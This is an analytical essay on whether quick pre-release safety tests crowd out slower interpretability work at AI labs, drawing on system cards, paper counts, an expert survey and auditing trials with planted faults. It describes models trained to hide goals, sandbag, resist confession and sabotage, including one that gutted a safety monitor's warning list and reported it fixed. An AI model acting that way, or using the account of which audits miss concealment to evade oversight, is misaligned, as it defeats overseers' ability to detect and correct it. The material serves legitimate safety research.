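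A lab can reasonably raise its estimate of the risk without finding a new fault if it learns that its tests are weaker than it thought. In the earlier invented example, the risk after a pass was 1.2% if the check caught 90% of faults and 7.6% if it caught only 30%. A lab that found out its check was the weaker kind should raise its estimate more than sixfold.

The August report contained another correction of this sort. Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous content. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that summarises the document for security specialists, says the company retroactively raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Anthropic kept a third rating, for the risk that AI speeds up research dangerously, at "low", but was less confident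 in it because its best tests no longer distinguished between strong models.

The change of rating affected Anthropic's plans less than test results affected OpenAI's. Anthropic said it wasn't slowing development broadly, while OpenAI announced a pause in some model work a few days later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) attributes the contrast to different views of how to manage the risk. Both companies were also preparing to go public. A rating can change without affecting what a lab does next, and if cheap and deep checks both feed into such a rating, neither has much direct influence on a release.

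### What the labs disclose

OpenAI's recent system cards cover more than dangerous abilities and refusals. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes more than 20 pages to alignment, including tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users about its code, or reports that a search tool is broken. It also includes results from the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. A longer section examines whether monitors can still rely on the model's written reasoning. No heading in either section mentions a study of the model's internals, though such work could appear under a more general heading. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November, with separate assessments of biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement abilities.

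OpenAI also publishes unfavorable results. It disclosed that GPT‑6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than its predecessor did in some tests. It also disclosed that both new models had become easier to talk out of their safety rules, a problem it then partly corrected.

Google's cards have some of the same limitations as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compared the three companies' cards and found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. These results depended on private test software, very large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Similar practices were common at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic gave more information than either about how its models compared with competitors' and whether test questions had leaked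 into its training data, although it had stopped reporting some details about such leaks.

Simula's researchers also criticized how Anthropic presented bad news. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included the result in its card, but under a headline the researchers considered reassuring. Someone who read only the summary could have been misled.

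Simula's comparison doesn't extend to Meta or xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers twelve companies, but it scores their safety policies, which describe what they intend to do, rather than their test results. On 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified, a task for which deep methods might be especially useful.

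Those scores are from 2025, and Anthropic, at least, has rewritten its policy since. Stelling and colleagues also caution that a written policy may not match what a company does. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a company tests its models badly, and neither comparison can show whether cheap checks dominate at Meta or xAI.

System cards also make quick tests look less consequential than they are, because labs usually don't publish cards for models they abandon early. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a card without making the model generally available. Someone who reads only system cards will mostly see models that passed, and may never see the tests that stopped the others.

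The cards are least helpful for detecting crowding out, because they don't normally list studies a lab considered and rejected. A lab that started a slow study of deception in March and dropped it in April to prepare for a release could publish the same card as a lab that never considered one.

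## What publication counts and expert surveys show

Research papers show some of the work that system cards leave out. Between 2022 and 2024, the leading labs published more papers on interpretability than on safety evaluations. This suggests that cheap checks were not crowding out deep methods in everything the labs do, since the labs would then be expected to publish little about deep methods such as interpretability.

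### Eighty papers from three labs

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers, who worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, searched the companies' websites and a public preprint archive for work from January 2022 to July 2024. They sorted each paper into the category that fitted it best.

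The largest group, 31 of the 80 papers found (39%), covered better ways to train models on human feedback. Nineteen (24%) were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to turn a model's weights into concepts people can understand. Nine (11%) were about safety evaluations, and only two (3%) were about "safety by design", which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in a certain way.

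The count of 19 interpretability papers to nine is hard to reconcile with a simple account of crowding out, but Anthropic wrote 12 of the 19, and the other two labs wrote about seven between them. Delaney and colleagues list 19 papers in this category but give the total as 17 in one passage. They suggest that the interest in interpretability may have more to do with Anthropic's values and history than with incentives all companies share.

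The evaluation category is also narrow. It excludes ten papers on robustness, which is how well a model handles unusual or hostile inputs. Including them would bring the evaluation count to 19, the same as interpretability, although some of them propose training methods rather than tests.

The count of two papers on safety by design is weaker evidence of crowding out, because labs would publish little on proofs of safety whether quick tests had displaced that work or nobody knew how to state the theorems.

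### Why papers and release decisions can differ

Paper counts underrepresent the tests that labs run before releasing a model. Labs report these tests in system cards, which aren't research papers, so a lab could run the same test on every model for two years without adding to the count. An interpretability paper adds to the count even if nobody ever uses its method to decide on a release.

Interpretability research is also "relatively unproblematic to publish", according to Delaney and colleagues, whereas a paper on resisting attacks could help the attackers. Labs also keep some evaluations private so that future models won't recognise them. Interpretability research suits academics too, because they can improve the techniques without access to the largest models.

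The count is good evidence that at least one lab was willing to pay for deep research. But a lab can fund an interpretability team and still release its models based on quick tests. Crowding out is more plausible in release decisions than in research budgets, because a team with 14 days to approve a model has less time for an inconclusive attempt than a research team with no deadline.

### What companies gain from each kind of research

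Because so much work stays unpublished, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind of research, considering the effects on its reputation, its dealings with regulators and how useful its products are. The table gives their conclusions for four of the eleven categories. The last is research on planted-fault models, which researchers deliberately train to have a hidden flaw.

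| Research | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Few customers notice, but it helps with hiring | Could help a company meet rules on explainable decisions, or bring those rules sooner | Indirect, possibly large |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Supports claims of safety, though a failed test can hurt | Governments increasingly require them | Can show how to make systems more capable |
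| Safety by design | 2 | Little public attention | Too speculative for a law to require | Unlikely to improve current systems |
| Planted-fault models | 1 | Could alarm the public | Could encourage new rules or create legal liability | Little |

Evaluations are the only one of the four that regulators increasingly require and that companies can use to tell customers their products are safe. This fits the premise that passing a cheap test satisfies most people who ask for evidence. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies could design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Paying outsiders to write the tests would only partly help, since companies may prefer to hire those who write easier ones. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments and philanthropists to fund work on evaluations regardless of how much companies do.

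The analysis also supports the idea that companies avoid slow, uncertain work even when no cheap check competes with it. Research on human feedback ranges from methods that already work to speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods that work, because the benefits would be sooner and more likely. That would hold back debate, but not because a safety check crowded it out, since the better-established training methods also make products more helpful and a company would want them anyway.

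The researchers predicted that companies would continue to neglect safety by design, because the research takes a long time and current methods have no well-developed replacement. They didn't expect interpretability research to become much less common. These predictions are their own judgements about incentives, and their analysis left out the values of companies' leaders and staff.

### What later counts add

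The IAPS count stops in July 2024, before Google DeepMind changed direction on interpretability. A larger count, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), runs to March 2025. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from six American universities and five companies (the three labs plus Meta and Microsoft), and classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Only 383 of those 1,178 had an author at one of the companies.

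Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Their results look more like a preference for cheap checks than the IAPS figures do, but the two studies use different categories. Strauss and colleagues count general performance benchmarks and robustness tests as testing. They also leave out system cards, so even their broad category misses much of labs' pre-release testing.

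They are more worried about how little research covers high-risk areas of everyday use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These areas accounted for only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities', after adjusting for how many of each paper's authors worked at each institution. Quick tests before release, if they are displacing anything, could be displacing the study of models in real use, which is often slow but doesn't have to involve looking inside the model. Anthropic found the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview by studying it in use.

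Strauss and colleagues also saw signs that public research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. A lab that publishes less may be doing just as much research, so changes in these counts are hard to interpret.

In January 2026, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimated the labs' priorities from 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. A language model classified each title as safety, capabilities or something else. The safety share seemed to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But a commenter on Finke's post pointed out that the count missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which are published on a separate site. Another argued that publication counts can't show how a lab divides its effort, because labs publish so little of their work on frontier models. Finke's categories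 also don't separate interpretability from evaluations.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) is the most detailed recent count by topic and covers the whole field. It includes 2,328 safety papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, again sorted by a language model. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers (28%), nearly twice as many as red-teaming (286) and evaluations of dangerous capabilities (55) combined. Researchers from Google DeepMind appeared on 107 of the papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. That is roughly a tenth of the total, so the topics mostly reflect what universities and other groups study. The count also leaves out the reports and blog posts in which labs publish much of their safety work.

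*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found that safety research at ten conferences grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290).

In the three-conference count, robustness to attacks was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023. This is evidence against the idea that cheap checks are crowding out deep research in the field as a whole.

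Silva also found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. Researchers may favour work that produces a score, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts people will when they are rewarded for measurable results. But interpretability papers can report automated scores too, so the figure doesn't show that researchers prefer behavioural tests.

### The 2025 expert survey

Publication counts can't show whether researchers thought the neglected work was worth doing. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 515 researchers a version of that question between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 answered. About half of the respondents were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or at non-profits.

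O'Brien and colleagues divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Respondents chose the broad categories they knew best, then said how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
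- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra, targeted funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance rating by its average tractability rating to get an overall score called "promise", with a maximum of 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question.

Practical tests ranked high, with six of the top ten areas involving better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Forecasting new capabilities came first. The table compares some of these areas with deeper methods, and its last column re-ranks the areas by importance alone.

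| Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Rank by promise | Rank by importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 1 | Joint 1 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 2 | Joint 5 |
| Evaluating deception and scheming | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 3 | Joint 3 |
| Understanding the mechanisms and limits of models' reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 12 | Joint 1 |
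| Validating and applying interpretability | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 13 | Joint 16 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 39 | Joint 19 |
| Formal verification | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 54 | 43 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 60 | 59 |

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to reveal what it knows but doesn't say. O'Brien and colleagues listed it, along with the study of how models reason, among the areas that experts rated important but not tractable on this budget. They expected these areas to need larger, multi-year programmes.

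The scores of 3.25 and 3.50 are above the neutral point of 3, so respondents leaned, on average, towards thinking that $10 million would help, and "not tractable" is a little strong. Most of the other areas in this group were kinds of security engineering. One of them, controlling access to a model's weights, had the widest gap of all, scoring 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. A low tractability score can therefore mean that the work is expensive, even if nobody expects it to end without an answer.

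### How the scoring penalises slow work

The tractability question combines cost, speed and the chance of success. Someone might be certain that a method would work after five years and $50 million, but disagree that $10 million over two years would produce significant advances. If everyone gave that method 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, its promise score would be 10, lower than the scores of 63 of the 76 areas in the ranking.

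The penalty is smaller when a long project makes visible progress along the way, because the statement requires only significant advances. It is largest for a method that produces nothing useful until it is finished. The word "measurable" also disadvantages work whose progress is hard to score. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their framing "will naturally disadvantage those directions" that are unlikely to produce usable results within two years. They chose it to help funders who must decide soon.

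Ranking the areas by importance alone removes this penalty, since the importance question has no time limit. The study of how models reason then rises from 12th place to joint first. Formal verification moves up only from 54th to 43rd, and feature and circuit analysis, the area closest to sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, from 60th to 59th. Besides marking these two areas down for being slow, respondents doubted that solving their main problems would reduce severe harm as much as work in other areas would. This is some of the better evidence that labs may be sensible to prefer evaluations to these particular deep methods.

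### How few people rated each area

The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, or about five per area. Twenty-nine areas had too few ratings to rank, and some ranked areas had only three.

With so few ratings, one person could change the order. Capability forecasting would have fallen from first place to third if one of the four people who rated its tractability had scored it a point lower. Understanding models' reasoning would have risen from 12th to sixth if one person had rated its tractability a point higher. The general preference for evaluations is more reliable than any single position because it appears across many areas. One of them, detecting abilities that a model has hidden or nobody has measured, had 16 ratings for each question and still came sixth.

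Formal verification had 11 ratings on each question, so its middling score is better supported than many of the others. The average score for feature and circuit analysis doesn't show how sharply experts disagreed about it. Its ratings had the second-widest spread in the survey, behind those for designing AI systems that are easier to verify. Validating and applying interpretability was among the five areas with the most agreement. Experts seem to agree that someone should find out whether interpretability methods are reliable, but disagree about how much further work on features and circuits would help.

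Many of the people O'Brien and colleagues invited had written the papers used as examples of each area. Respondents may have favoured their own fields, which nobody can check because the survey was anonymous. The survey also asked where to spend additional research money, not which tests to run on a finished model. Developing a new evaluation could be worth $10 million even if labs already rely too heavily on existing ones.

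### What evaluators and lab staff report

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, lists solid evaluations among Anthropic's recent progress. Good evaluation work can therefore improve a lab's reputation, as Delaney and colleagues expected. The index also says companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. A lab with such a framework could ignore a bad result, whether it came from a quick test or a deep study.

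Interviews could reveal more about why testers choose one method over another, including trade-offs that never reach a system card. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, in which 22 people who work on red-teaming explained their choices and discussed challenges and limitations. But several participants were students, whose constraints differ from those of a lab preparing a release. *Organization Matters* (2025) is based on interviews with 17 red-teamers from industry and universities, including two pilot interviews used to refine the questions. Both studies concentrate on red-teaming, so they can't show how a lab chooses between a short red-teaming exercise and a slow study of a model's internals.

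No survey of evaluators or lab staff seems to include a question about how often their studies end without an answer, or what happens to the people who ran them. The closest item in the O'Brien survey was an open question about the main technical, organisational or regulatory obstacles to progress. Respondents could mention inconclusive studies in their answers, but were not asked to count them.

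Without that number, nobody can work out how long deep studies take, on average, to produce an answer. The earlier example used an assumed success rate of 30%, and at 10% each answer would take three times as long. A lab could estimate its own rate by listing every deep study it started in the past year, including the abandoned ones, and recording which changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

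## Tests of cheap and deep checks on models with planted faults

When a safety check finds nothing wrong with a real model, nobody can be sure that there was nothing to find. Tests on real models therefore can't show the check's detection rate. Researchers get around this by training a flaw into a model and asking someone who doesn't know what it is to look for it. If they include some sound models in the trial, they can estimate the detection rate $d$ and the false-alarm rate $f$ together:

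$$d \approx \frac{\text{faulty models flagged}}{\text{faulty models tested}}, \qquad f \approx \frac{\text{sound models flagged}}{\text{sound models tested}}$$

Trials on these models with planted faults (also called model organisms) are the most direct test of the fifth premise of the crowding-out argument, that deep methods would have been worth their cost.

### The 2025 auditing game

Much of the later work builds on an experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it when questioned. The objective was to get high ratings from reward models, the automated scorers that rate a model's answers during training. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart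 and colleagues, 2026). One method, described in *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), was to examine the model's internals by checking which features of a sparse autoencoder were active.

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so Anthropic later gave the same model to an agent that could chat with it, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had also used the game while developing the agent, so these figures may overstate the agent's ability.

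Anthropic also used repeated runs to compare tools, and found that interpretability and semantic search were key to winning. Semantic search looks for passages in the training data by meaning instead of exact wording. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) treats this kind of data analysis as a third way to audit a model, alongside black-box and white-box techniques.

Because semantic search succeeded, the game is weaker evidence that labs need interpretability. A developer can search its own training data without studying the model's activations. But the search works only if the cause of a fault appears in the data in a form that someone would recognise. If a flaw emerged from millions of small rewards, there might be no passage that reveals it, and outside testers rarely have the data. The game is better evidence that just talking to a model often isn't enough to find its faults.

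### Anthropic's tests of its own audit

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) uses this game and three other exercises to argue that the company's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 would have caught a dangerous model.

| Planted fault | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One Haiku 3.5 model with a hidden objective | Four human teams | Three teams found it |
| Ten odd behaviours in Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Automated behavioural audit | Found seven |
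| Four Claude Sonnet 4 variants with subtle misalignment | Automated audit and a brief human review | All four looked worse than comparable models |
| Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 variants that sabotaged Anthropic, plus two sound models | Automated audit and one researcher | All five classified correctly |

In the second exercise, Anthropic put the odd behaviours into the model's instructions instead of training them in, which may make them easier or harder to find. One of the three missed behaviours was subtle sandbagging, in which the model did poor research that an auditor could mistake for a lack of skill. Anthropic considers that miss relevant to the dangers it worries about most.

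The third exercise used more realistic faults, because Anthropic produced them with variants of its normal training process. In all four faulty models, the brief review found deception serious enough to trigger a major investigation. It also found milder problems in the four models meant as a healthy comparison.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe the fourth exercise in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data. One saboteur, asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, emptied the monitor's list of warning signs and reported that it was working again. An automated agent tested the three saboteurs and two sound models, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher then had two hours to read what he could and decide which models were saboteurs. He put the probability of being a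 saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each sound model.

The agent alone had exposed only one of the three. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence got lost when it averaged the scores and wrote an overall summary. Two hours of human reading therefore raised the number of saboteurs found from one to three, and nobody needed to look inside the models. (The agent would have managed on its own if the sound models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones, since all three saboteurs would then have stood out.)

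The result is encouraging for catching obvious sabotage, but the sabotaging models hadn't learned to hide what they were doing. The test also included only three sabotaging models, and a check that catches only half of such models would still catch all three one time in eight.

Anthropic concludes from the four exercises that its methods catch at least a large majority of the concerning behaviours it studied, though in weaker models than Opus 4.6. Only the 2025 game involved a serious effort to make the fault hard to find.

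The audit of Opus 4.6 also included several person-weeks of open-ended work by interpretability researchers. Anthropic thinks this work would probably have caught a misaligned goal that was active in many situations, but probably not one that was active only in situations nobody examined. These are judgements, and we can't calculate a detection rate from the work because nobody knows whether Opus 4.6 had such a goal. The work took much longer than the two-hour review, and there is less evidence about how well it works.

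### Thirteen sets of tools on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, built AuditBench, the largest comparison of quick tests with white-box tools. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invented citations about AI safety.

The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, using either thousands of example conversations that showed it or 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method had the model imitate evasive answers, while the stronger one also penalised it for confessing. These combinations produced 56 models.

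The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the default condition it could only chat with the model, and in each of the other twelve it had one extra tool. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model in each condition, for a total of about 11,600 investigations. The agent could submit ten guesses per run, and they counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
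|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and simple black-box sampling tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. In user sampling, the model writes what the user might say next, and in text completion it continues raw text outside any conversation. None of these helped until Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent a second AI model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. The techniques were the same, so most of the gain came from using them more often and with more inventive prompts.

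The five white-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. The next table shows their average effect compared with chat alone.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average change with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points better |
| Example conversations | Milder | About the same |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

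This is a problem for the fifth premise, because the main reason to look inside a model is that it might hide something in conversation, yet the white-box tools helped least on the models trained most heavily to conceal. Black-box tools also had trouble with some of these models. When a model had learned a behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

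Some tools helped much more on particular models than they did on average. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On the version trained with documents and the milder concealment, the agent found this in one of 16 runs by chatting, and in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features about regulation and criticism of government. With an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), it succeeded in 14 runs. It succeeded in 15 with either automated prefilling or automated text completion, so quick black-box tools did about as well as the best white-box one.

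Another set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behavior. With automated user sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the simulated users kept introducing themselves as Anthropic staff.

The comparison favoured the black-box tools in one respect. The automated black-box tools could write new prompts based on the agent's latest idea, while the sparse autoencoder, the activation oracles and a third interpretability tool always analysed the model's activity on the same 50 generic prompts. Those prompts may never trigger a behaviour that appears only when, for example, the user works at Anthropic. Anthropic had the same worry about its interpretability work on Opus 4.6. A fairer trial would also let the white-box tools use prompts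 based on the agent's ideas.

Labs also need to know the false-alarm rate, which AuditBench can't measure because every model in it has a planted behaviour. If a model has only one fault, an auditor who submits ten guesses is wrong about at least nine of them, and in a real audit someone would have to investigate all ten.

### Tools that work until an auditor uses them

Some tools gave the agent useful evidence, but it failed to turn that evidence into an answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap". For example, one set of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder provided a good clue by finding features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

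Tools also misled the agent. Honesty steering is meant to make a model more truthful, but the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The agent also neglected a good tool, never using simple text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Activation oracles show how much a tool's results can depend on the test. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tried them on four tasks. In three, a model was concealing a secret, and the researchers asked the oracle one direct question. In the fourth, a model had learned something harmful, such as giving risky financial advice, and the researchers added the oracle to an existing set-up built around an auditing agent. The oracles matched or beat the best existing method, white-box or black-box, on three of the four tasks. On models that had learned to hint at a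 secret word without saying it, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. This white-box check takes little compute: training an oracle took 10 hours on a single H100 chip for a model with eight billion parameters, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion.

In AuditBench, the agent did better with an activation oracle than with chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours, but the automated black-box tools worked better overall. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, in which case an auditor could have learned as much by reading the text.

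The gap may shrink with better agents. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a more capable one, or a person, might have recognised what the programming features meant. For now, a lab that chooses tools by how well they perform on their own could easily pick one that makes its audits worse.

### A game in which behaviour was misleading

Quick behavioural tests did badly in a game about sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues ran the game at the UK AI Security Institute with partners including Anthropic, and reported it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A red team prepared five models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that they had the hidden ability. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double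 negatives.

A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, flagging one of the two sandbaggers and all three sound models. In this small sample, the flag rate was twice as high for sound models as for sandbaggers, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5 by the earlier definition. A flag was therefore weak evidence that a model was sound.

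The blue team relied too much on behaviour. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model, so their wrong answers looked natural, while the harmless habits of the sound models looked suspicious. Across many tests, the probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger that the transcripts hadn't revealed. But the sound models' habits also set off false alarms, and the team found it hard to tell which results to trust. This is the best example in these trials of a white-box tool detecting something that behavioural checks miss, but it still didn't lead the auditors to the right answer.

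The blue team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, including the one the team had missed. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so improvement was an unreliable sign of sandbagging, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. But a lab that mainly wants to know how capable a model is can train it on one example and run the test again, without deciding whether it was sandbagging.

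That remedy is cheap and requires the ability to train the model, but no understanding of its internals. Taylor and colleagues caution that the abilities of a password-locked model may be easier to recover than those of a model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal. They also had only ten models across a practice game and the final game, too few to estimate detection rates with any confidence.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

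The main objection to all these trials is that a planted fault may differ from one that arises by accident. Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model intensively on one narrow topic, which can leave obvious traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 such models with those of the original models. An agent given these comparisons identified the training topic significantly more often than agents with only black-box access, even when the text it analysed was unrelated to that topic. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong.

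Another favourable result has the same weakness. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found that information from a model's internals helped an auditor guess the model's secret in most settings. But for the models with a secret word, the training had made white-box methods unrealistically effective. Two of the better results for white-box tools therefore provide little evidence of what those tools would find in a model with a fault that nobody planted.

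Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection by training 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily white-box tools could find a quirk still depended heavily on the training method. One method mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. It usually produced models whose quirks were among the hardest to find with activation oracles or steering.

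The researchers also trained 96 models to imitate the outputs of a model that already had a quirk. An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk in these models 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained models. Mixing unrelated data into the training is often recommended to make planted faults more realistic, but it had no consistent effect. Oracles did worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four.

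If narrow training mostly makes white-box tools look better than they are, it strengthens the AuditBench result, because the black-box tools won anyway. But planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that make auditing harder. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined a published set of models that had learned a secret rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and, unlike a normal model, gave no reasons when asked. If an auditor fails on such a model, the damage may be more to blame than the tool.

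The logit lens is a simple interpretability tool that turns the activations in a middle layer into a list of likely next words. Wang and colleagues found that, among 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, it worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Damaged models may therefore make some white-box tools look worse than they are.

Their proposed repair is to average the weights of the model with the fault and the original model:

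$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{faulty}}$$

The fault is at full strength at $q = 1$ and gone at $q = 0$. In one model with a planted bias about patients' age, lowering $q$ to 0.8 left the bias about as common as before, while the model's other abilities moved back towards normal.

Wang and colleagues had an AI agent audit 163 models with planted biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing a low dose for Asian patients. All three white-box tools they tried improved the audits for racial bias, but honesty steering made the audits for age bias worse. Black-box audits did much better when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). White-box tools should therefore be most useful when a model acts on something it doesn't write down, although current tools often fail there too, as they did on the AuditBench models with the strongest concealment training.

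More varied and realistic planted faults could answer much of the objection. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways, and Anthropic's four variants with subtle misalignment show that a lab can produce faults with something close to its normal training. A large set of such models, mixed with sound ones, would give more trustworthy detection rates, but only for the kinds of fault that researchers had thought to plant.

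### Slow studies still lack a score

Most of the white-box tools in these trials, such as probes, activation oracles and ready-made sparse autoencoders, can give a result within hours, so their failure shows little about whether a month-long attempt to explain a model's behaviour would succeed. The human teams in the 2025 game came closer to such an attempt, but they all studied the same model. In their November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods for studying a model's mechanisms are good enough for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

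Cheap checks crowd out deep methods partly because deep methods take so long to test. AuditBench could run 11,600 investigations because each ended after the agent had written 25,000 tokens. If one researcher spent 30 days on each of just 20 models with planted faults, the work would take 600 days, and some of those studies would end without an answer.

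## Which parts of interpretability labs have adopted

Labs have had to decide how much to spend on interpretability without knowing how often a slow study would succeed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, made one of the field's largest bets, on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which split a model's activations into many separate features. In March 2025 the team reported a test in which SAEs did worse than a much simpler tool, and shifted its effort to other research. Sam Marks, who had led the 2025 auditing game at Anthropic, thought the test was a poor way to judge SAEs. If he was right, the team may have dropped a deep method too early.

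### A test of sparse autoencoders

The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, including the expensive Gemma Scope suite, hoping they would reveal the concepts a model really uses. Nobody has a list of those concepts to check against, so researchers mostly judged an SAE by how accurately it could rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. These scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful. Looking back, the team thought its first six months of work had taught it little about whether SAEs would succeed.

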